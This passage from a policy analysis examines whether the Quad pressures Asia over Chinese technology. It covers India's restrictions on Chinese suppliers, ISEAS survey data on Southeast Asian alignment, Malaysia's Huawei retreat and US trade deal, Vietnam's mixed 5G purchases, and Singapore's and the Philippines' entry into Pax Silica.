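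Low American interest probably mattered more than the contacts with Xi, because the Manila summit took place only two days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Manila was also convenient, since all four leaders had reason to be there for the meetings of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and Trump did not have to make a separate trip to India. They could have tried to meet the same way in October 2025, when the American, Japanese and Australian leaders went to ASEAN's meetings in Kuala Lumpur. Modi joined those by video and cited the Diwali holiday, though Indian commentators suspected that he wanted to avoid Trump. So India may be partly responsible for the delay, but the cause would be a quarrel with Washington rather than reluctance to offend Beijing.

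Zhang (2025), in *Perspectives from Chinese scholarship on India's role in the Quad*, describes a 2019 article by Zhang Li and Wang Hongxu that advised Beijing to make use of American tariffs on India. Trump's later tariffs can at most have sped up the thaw between India and China, which began before he returned to office. Modi's trip to Tianjin seemed to support the article's advice because it came four days after the 50 per cent rate took effect, but the thaw was already ten months old.

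### Does India restrain the Quad?

Ashley Tellis, an American scholar of Indian foreign policy, has long argued that Washington expects too much of India. In *America's Bad Bet on India* (2023), he wrote that India, which borders China and is much weaker, would stay out of any American confrontation with Beijing that did not threaten India directly. In his view, this limits what the Quad can do. In his 2025 paper, he notes that China's economy is nearly five times the size of India's and would still be almost twice as large in 2050 if India grew at 6 per cent a year and China at only 2. Tellis concludes that India will need American help for decades and is unwise to keep its distance from Washington.

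Dhruva Jaishankar, who runs the think tank ORF America and is the foreign minister's son, replied in *The Nimble Power* (2025) that Tellis had mischaracterised India's objectives and left out what successive Indian governments had done. Smith's earlier answer in *India and the Quad* (2019) is more useful here. Smith accepted that India was the Quad's most reluctant member but thought it had been the most steadfast in confronting Beijing elsewhere. India's restrictions over the next two years fit that description well. Tellis is persuasive about a war over Taiwan but less so about chips and telecoms, and no technology project that India blocked in the Quad has come to light.

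Sullivan de Estrada argues instead that India's membership changes what the Quad can become. She says India has declined "an overt, collective strategy of Chinese containment" and wants a regional order that leaves room for productive relations with China. Modi told the other leaders in 2024 that the Quad was against no one. India is a major reason for the Quad's military restraint, since the other members could hardly turn the group into an alliance without India.

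India's influence on the Quad's technology diplomacy is harder to see. India signed the ministers' statement in Atlanta, and Jaishankar said he had raised the need to counter non-market practices. India may have helped keep China's name out of the text, but Australia and the United States had their own reasons not to name China, so the text would probably have omitted it anyway.

Critics within India worry instead that Washington is restraining India. Bhagwat (2026), in *In a Gilded Cage*, writes that a series of American frameworks, from tariff threats to Pax Silica, is gradually dismantling India's strategic autonomy. On the Quad itself, the Madras Courier essay *The Quad Trap* argues that Washington sees India as a "recruit" and not as a partner who helps set the agenda. In ThePrint's *Optics are not policies. India should stay the course on the Quad* (2026), by contrast, Monish Tourangbam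 calls India's engagement with the Quad an expression of strategic autonomy.

The easing of March 2026 counts against the strongest version of Bhagwat's argument, because India relaxed its rules on Chinese capital just as the United States was tightening its own. A weaker version is more plausible. Bhandari points out that an Indian chip-packaging company or AI start-up that accepts a Chinese minority stake may have trouble with the American committee that screens foreign investment if it later wants a partner or an acquisition in the United States. Indian companies could therefore turn down Chinese money that their own government permits. But that leverage belongs to the United States, and the Quad has neither tariffs nor an investment committee.

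### Beijing's view of India

Chinese experts seem to find India's membership reassuring. Chen Hong, the Shanghai academic who complained about the Atlanta statement, told Deng and Chu that India wants to develop its own industry and does not automatically follow Washington. Zhang reviewed a small sample of seven Chinese journal articles from 2019 to 2023, whose authors agreed that India's strategic autonomy makes an "Asian NATO" unlikely. One author, Chen Jianshan, advised that China "need not be overly anxious" about India's attitude.

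The reassurance is mostly about a military alliance. Beijing is less relaxed about India reducing its economic reliance on China, which Wang Shida, another of the seven authors, listed among the benefits India gets from the Quad. When Modi said in July 2026 that India and Japan would work more closely on critical minerals, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that such cooperation should not target any third party or create exclusive "small blocs", according to Xinhua's *China says cooperation between countries should not target third party* (2026).

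Guo used almost the same words that Beijing uses about the Quad, though the arrangement had only two members and did not include the United States. If Beijing considers it bloc-building when two large importers try to buy minerals elsewhere, its complaint is as much about losing customers as about American strategy. China's own restrictions on magnet exports had given India a strong reason to look for other suppliers.

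### Refusing an alliance, excluding a supplier

India has refused to join an "Asian NATO" but has used procurement rules to keep out Chinese suppliers. An alliance is a promise about what a country will do in a war, while a government can adopt a procurement rule and still attend BRICS summits and buy Russian oil. The argument from India's membership confuses these two kinds of commitment, because India's refusal of an alliance cannot show that the Quad's technology programme is harmless to Chinese companies.

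India's restrictions also do not show that the Quad contains China. The main ones either preceded the Quad's technology programme or grew out of earlier decisions, and no joint decision appears to have changed them. The restrictions were aimed at China and lost Chinese companies a great deal of business in a country with more than a billion mobile subscriptions, but they fell well short of holding China back, as its exports to India kept growing fast.

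A critic could still argue that the Quad extends the effects of such national decisions to other countries. Having closed its own 5G market to Huawei, India has an interest in other countries buying Open RAN equipment, some of which Indian companies hope to sell. The Quad's telecoms projects could serve that interest even if India never joins an alliance. This argument is plausible, but no known contract supports it yet.

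India's caution also limits only its own participation. India can refuse to sign a Quad text, but it cannot stop the other members from acting without it, as they did with the East Micronesia Cable. Better evidence of containment would be a new Indian restriction on Chinese technology that followed a Quad decision while the border with China was calm. Since the 2024 border deal, India's closest step has been signing Pax Silica, which is not a Quad agreement.

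## What Southeast Asian surveys and purchasing decisions show

Southeast Asian governments came under pressure over Chinese technology in 2025 and 2026. In the best-documented cases, Washington applied it through tariffs, export rules and warnings about investment, and the Quad played no visible part. Critics who say the Quad forces the region to choose between technology blocs can therefore show that the pressure exists, but they have only weak evidence that it comes from the Quad.

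Their charge extends an older worry about ASEAN centrality, the principle that ASEAN should lead the region's diplomacy. Fulcrum's *Southeast Asians’ View of Quad and AUKUS*, an analysis of survey results from 2022, describes fears that the Quad and AUKUS, a defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, could undermine that principle and raise the risk of confrontation with China. Wang Yi played on the same fears in Kuala Lumpur in 2020.

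### Surveys of the region's elites

The best-known survey of Southeast Asian opinion on these matters is *The State of Southeast Asia*, run by the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore. The 2026 edition (Lin, Martinus and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,008 responses from all eleven ASEAN countries between 5 January and 20 February. When asked which rival ASEAN should align with if it had no choice, 52 per cent of respondents chose China and 48 per cent chose the United States. The United States had led in 2025, and China had led in 2024 by 50.5 per cent to 49.5, according to Malay Mail (2026).

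| Country | Chose China, 2025 (%) | Chose China, 2026 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 72.2 | 80.1 | +7.9 |
| Malaysia | 70.8 | 68.0 | −2.8 |
| Singapore | 47.1 | 66.3 | +19.2 |
| Timor-Leste | 40.9 | 58.2 | +17.3 |
| Thailand | 55.6 | 55.0 | −0.6 |
| Brunei | 55.0 | 53.5 | −1.5 |
| Laos | 51.0 | 49.7 | −1.3 |
| Vietnam | 26.5 | 40.8 | +14.3 |
| Cambodia | 43.0 | 39.0 | −4.0 |
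| Myanmar | 42.3 | 38.6 | −3.7 |
| Philippines | 13.6 | 23.2 | +9.6 |
| ASEAN average | 47.7 | 52.0 | +4.3 |

Six countries moved slightly towards the United States, but China took the lead in the regional average, mainly because of large shifts in Singapore and Vietnam. The average gives every country equal weight, so fewer than 70 respondents from Timor-Leste count for as much as 236 from Indonesia. Timor-Leste was added to the average in 2026, but China would have led without it, with 51.4 per cent.

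Donald Trump probably contributed to the change. Asked about their main geopolitical concerns, 51.9 per cent of respondents named American leadership under him, slightly more than named aggressive behaviour in the South China Sea. But the institute recruits respondents from selected groups rather than at random, so some of the change may reflect who happened to answer.

About nine in ten of the respondents had a university degree, and the institute screened them for knowledge of ASEAN and interest in current affairs, so they are not a cross-section of the public. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Pushing Southeast Asia Toward China* describes the survey as a poll of elites but still the best available gauge of opinion in the region. Most of the respondents are not policymakers either. In the 2026 sample, 42.9 per cent worked in the private sector, 21.1 per cent were government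 officials and 19.5 per cent were researchers.

The bigger problem is that hardly anyone wants to choose. When Lin and colleagues asked how ASEAN should respond to the rivalry, only 6.3 per cent said it had to pick a side. More than half wanted ASEAN to become more resilient and united, and another 24.1 per cent wanted it to continue siding with neither power. Lee Hsien Loong, then Singapore's prime minister, said in November 2018 that he would much rather not take sides, but that circumstances might one day force ASEAN to choose.

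The forced-choice question also doesn't cover chips, mobile networks or AI. A Singaporean banker who had to pick a side might choose China because of trade and still want her bank's data on American servers.

### Asking about the Quad itself

The South China Morning Post's *Southeast Asians are warming to the Quad* reports results from three earlier editions of the ISEAS survey that asked about the Quad directly. In 2020, 54.2 per cent of respondents thought the Quad had a negative effect or no effect on the region's security. In 2022, 58.5 per cent agreed that strengthening it would be constructive. In 2024, 73.1 per cent thought cooperation between ASEAN and the Quad would benefit the region or complement ASEAN's own efforts.

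Opinion of the Quad may well have improved, but these figures cannot show by how much, because the institute asked a different question each time. The 2020 figure also combines people who thought the Quad harmful with people who thought it irrelevant. A respondent could also welcome cooperation with the Quad on disaster relief or vaccines while resenting advice about which companies' routers to buy.

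In 2026 Lin and colleagues asked about informal groupings in general, naming the Quad alongside AUKUS, BRICS and others. A third of respondents wanted ASEAN to discourage its members from joining such groups, and 29.4 per cent wanted members to be wary of any that might undermine ASEAN centrality. Only 15.4 per cent thought each country should be free to join whatever suited it. Respondents may have been thinking more of BRICS, which Indonesia had joined the year before, than of the Quad, which has never admitted a fifth member.

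The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, had asked about this earlier, in a 2018 survey of 276 officials, soldiers, academics, students and others in the ten countries that then made up ASEAN. According to The Strategist's *Support for the Quad outweighs scepticism in Southeast Asia*, 44 per cent thought that the Quad complemented ASEAN's security arrangements and 21 per cent that it challenged them. Thirty-six per cent considered the Quad a necessary "anti-China bulwark", while 21 per cent considered that view of it dangerous.

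Half of the Singaporean respondents saw danger in an anti-China Quad, but none of the Vietnamese or Filipino respondents did. The survey averaged fewer than 30 respondents per country, so the exact percentages are unreliable, though a gap that large is probably real. The most common concern, mentioned by 48 per cent of respondents, was that the four members had diverging interests and an unclear mission. Provoking China came second. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, since it predates the technology programme by about three years. No survey has yet measured reactions to the SI Accelerator.

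### Malaysia, Huawei and the American trade deal

Purchases and trade agreements are better evidence than hypothetical alignments, because they require governments to commit money or make concessions. Malaysia's are the most revealing. On 19 May 2025 Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister, announced that Malaysia would be the first country to run Huawei's Ascend AI servers "at national scale", with 3,000 units by 2026. Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025) reported that the government distanced itself from her statement a day later. The trade ministry said it was a private project between Huawei and Skyvast, a local firm.

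Officials gave no reason for the retreat, but American pressure is a fairly safe inference. Only days earlier, the US Commerce Department had warned companies about the legal risks of using Ascend chips. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, cited Teo's announcement as proof of China's growing reach, according to Malay Mail (2025). Huawei said that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia, according to the same report, so the government may have had little to cancel. Anwar Ibrahim, the prime minister, insisted that Malaysia remained "fiercely independent" in the technology rivalry (Domino Theory's *Malaysia’s Retraction of Support for Huawei-Powered Sovereign AI Project*).

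Two months later Malaysia began requiring a permit for any export, transshipment or transit of American AI chips. AFP's *Malaysia clamps down on export, transit of US-made AI chips* (2025) noted that Washington had already complained about chips passing through the country. The rule helps to enforce American controls against China, but it does not stop a Malaysian company from buying Chinese chips for its own use.

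The trade agreement that Trump and Anwar signed on 26 October 2025 went much further. Its text, published by The American Presidency Project as *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), obliged Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and to keep its companies from undermining them. Malaysia also agreed to cooperate in restricting business with companies on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist that includes Huawei. It had to consult Washington before signing any digital trade agreement that endangered essential American interests. If it made a new trade deal with a country that endangered those interests, and consultations failed, the United States could end the agreement and restore its higher tariff.

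Malaysians argued most about Article 5.1. When the United States restricts imports from another country on security grounds and notifies Malaysia, the article requires Malaysia to adopt a measure "with equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timetable for one. MITI, the Malaysian trade ministry, denied that this meant following American sanctions and said the two governments would have to discuss any measure first. The ministry had some basis for this, since the article refers to "a shared economic or national security concern" and Malaysia could deny sharing one. But the wording is mandatory, and a government facing a tariff might find it hard to refuse.

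Tengku Zafrul Aziz, then Malaysia's trade minister, was fairly candid about the bargain. "This is the geopolitical reality we face as a freely trading nation," he told lawmakers, according to a press report carried by BRICS Info. In return, Malaysia got a tariff of 19 per cent, down from 25.

The agreement then broke down for reasons unrelated to Huawei. On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the law Trump had used for the tariffs did not authorise them. In March, Johari Abdul Ghani, Zafrul's successor, declared the agreement "null and void" (The Star's *ART is ‘null and void’, Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026)). RANE's *Kuala Lumpur declares trade deal null and void* (2026) called its legal status unclear because neither government had given formal written notice of termination. Malaysia had also never ratified the agreement, as Griffith University's *Malaysia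 and the United States* notes, so the technology clauses may never have been binding.

These clauses come closer than anything else in the region to a written demand that a country take sides on technology. The United States used a tariff to obtain them, in an agreement the Quad had no part in. Malaysia disowned them within weeks of the tariff losing its legal basis.

### Vietnam buys from both sides

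In 2020 Vietnam joined the Clean Network, an American initiative whose members pledged not to use 5G equipment from Huawei or ZTE. Five years later, Vietnam's state-owned operators began buying from both. Guarascio reported for Reuters in November 2025 that a consortium including Huawei had won a $23 million contract in April and that ZTE had won at least two contracts together worth more than $20 million. Ericsson and Nokia kept the core of the network, and Huawei lost several other bids.

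By March 2026 Mobifone, Vietnam's third-largest operator, was talking to Chinese companies about a substantial part of its 5G network, according to The Star's *Vietnam eyes new 5G deals with Chinese tech firms* (2026). The talks are more striking because Mobifone belongs to the public security ministry. American officials had warned a visiting Vietnamese delegation in February that relying on "non-trusted" network providers could jeopardise future American investment. Vietnamese officials answered such warnings by saying Chinese equipment was cheaper and reliable. That same month Hanoi approved a pilot of the American satellite internet service Starlink on preferential terms.

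The United States again applied most of the pressure, with support from other Western officials. Chinese influence is harder to trace. Relations between Hanoi and Beijing were warming, and the first Huawei contract came weeks after Trump announced tariffs on Vietnamese goods, but Guarascio could not establish a link between the tariffs and the contracts. No source describes China making threats, and price and better relations may be enough to explain the purchases.

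Although the contracts are small, they show that a government could accept an American request in 2020, stop complying five years later and keep buying American technology. This hedging is hard to reconcile with the idea that the region must already choose between two blocs.

### Singapore and the Philippines in Pax Silica

Only two Southeast Asian countries had joined the American-led Pax Silica by June 2026, when it had 24 signatories (Asia Society, *ASEAN hedges with Pax Silica*, 2026). Signatories to its declaration seek to build "trusted" information networks, including data centres and fibre-optic cables (Ng, *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*, 2025). Singapore signed at the start, in December 2025, and the Philippines followed in April 2026. Washington recruited both, but there is no public sign that it threatened either.

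These decisions often don't match the ISEAS survey results, so an alignment poll is evidently a poor guide to what a country will buy or sign. Two-thirds of Singaporean respondents would pick China if forced to choose between it and the United States, yet Singapore signed an American technology declaration. Most Vietnamese respondents would pick the United States, but Vietnam is buying Chinese 5G equipment. Malaysian respondents favour China by about two to one, but their government agreed to follow American export controls. Opinion and policy clearly match only in the Philippines.

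The Philippines is also a counterexample to the claim that Washington is forcing the region to take sides. China's coast guard regularly confronts Philippine vessels in the South China Sea, and 55 per cent of Filipino respondents expected relations with Beijing to get worse over the next three years. The Philippines was the only ASEAN country where a majority expected this. Manila has sought closer defence ties with the United States, Japan and Australia, and Ragas argues in *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* that it could use its place in Pax Silica to win deeper defence commitments. In October 2026 Jose Manuel Romualdez, the Philippine ambassador in Washington, said he hoped ASEAN would become like NATO and be able to handle its own security. He also signalled talks of the "Squad", in which the Philippines takes India's place beside the other three Quad members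 (The Star's *Quad confirmed, Manila envoy signals likely ‘Squad’ talks before Trump-Xi summit* (2026)).

Under Pax Silica, the Philippines plans a manufacturing hub of about 1,600 hectares north of Manila, and protesters there have called the project a "massive sellout" of land and sovereignty. In *The bill for Manila’s Pax Silica ‘development’ is far from settled*, a *Global Times* commentary, Liu (2026) emphasizes that around 1,000 indigenous Aeta people could be displaced. Chinese state media have an obvious interest in such stories, but that doesn't invalidate the residents' complaint.

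### The Quad's offer, and its name

The Quad answers the charge partly with standard diplomatic language. Its leaders ended their Manila release by reaffirming "unwavering support for ASEAN centrality and unity". More substantially, they offered help with "trusted" AI through the Accelerator. The release, as published by the Prime Minister of Australia, attaches no condition about Chinese suppliers and does not bar governments that accept help from also buying from Huawei.

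That is better than an explicit ban for a country such as Vietnam, but it is not much of a guarantee. American officials used the Quad's word, "trusted", when they warned Hanoi about its networks. Because the Quad has not defined the word, a Vietnamese official who hears it from both might reasonably assume that both mean the same thing by it.

People who work on the Quad know that its name can be a handicap. *Meeting the moment* (2026), the United States Studies Centre's account of the Sydney discussion, records that some participants found the Quad's "branding" unhelpful in Southeast Asia and the Indian Ocean. It also says that smaller countries would rather deal with one country at a time on training and equipment for maritime security. The ISEAS survey gives these views some support. Japan is the region's most trusted power, at 65.6 per cent, against 44.0 per cent for the United States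 and 38.5 per cent for India. A Japanese project that takes the Quad label probably gains little from it and attracts the suspicion directed at the other members.

Other participants thought the Quad's members worried too much about being called anti-China. They argued that this fear leads the Quad to "self-deter" and make offers so weak that governments lose nothing by turning them down. They also pointed to polls in which the region's view of the Quad was broadly positive.

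Their complaint is awkward for the critics, because governments that can refuse the Quad's offers without penalty are not being forced to choose. Washington could threaten Malaysia with a tariff and Vietnam with the loss of investment, but the Quad has made no comparable threat in public. Stronger offers could change this. If the Accelerator grew large enough for a government to depend on it, the members could use the money to influence which suppliers that government chose. The critics' charge would then be more plausible, unless the members published terms that left recipients free to buy Chinese equipment as well.
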